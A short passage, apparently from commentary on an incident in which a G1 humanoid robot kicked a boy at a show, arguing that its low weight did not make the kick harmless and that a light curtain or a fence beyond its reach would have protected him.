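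Nobody has shown that a component of the G1 failed. If the robot was following its program, a self-test before the show would have found nothing wrong. It is unclear whether the robot had any function meant to stop the kick when someone came close. Siemens put the same type of robot behind a light curtain in its work cell.

The G1 weighs a little over 30 kg, about as much as NEO, so a low weight doesn't make a fast kick harmless. A fence placed beyond the robot's reach would have kept the boy safe whether or not the robot could detect him.
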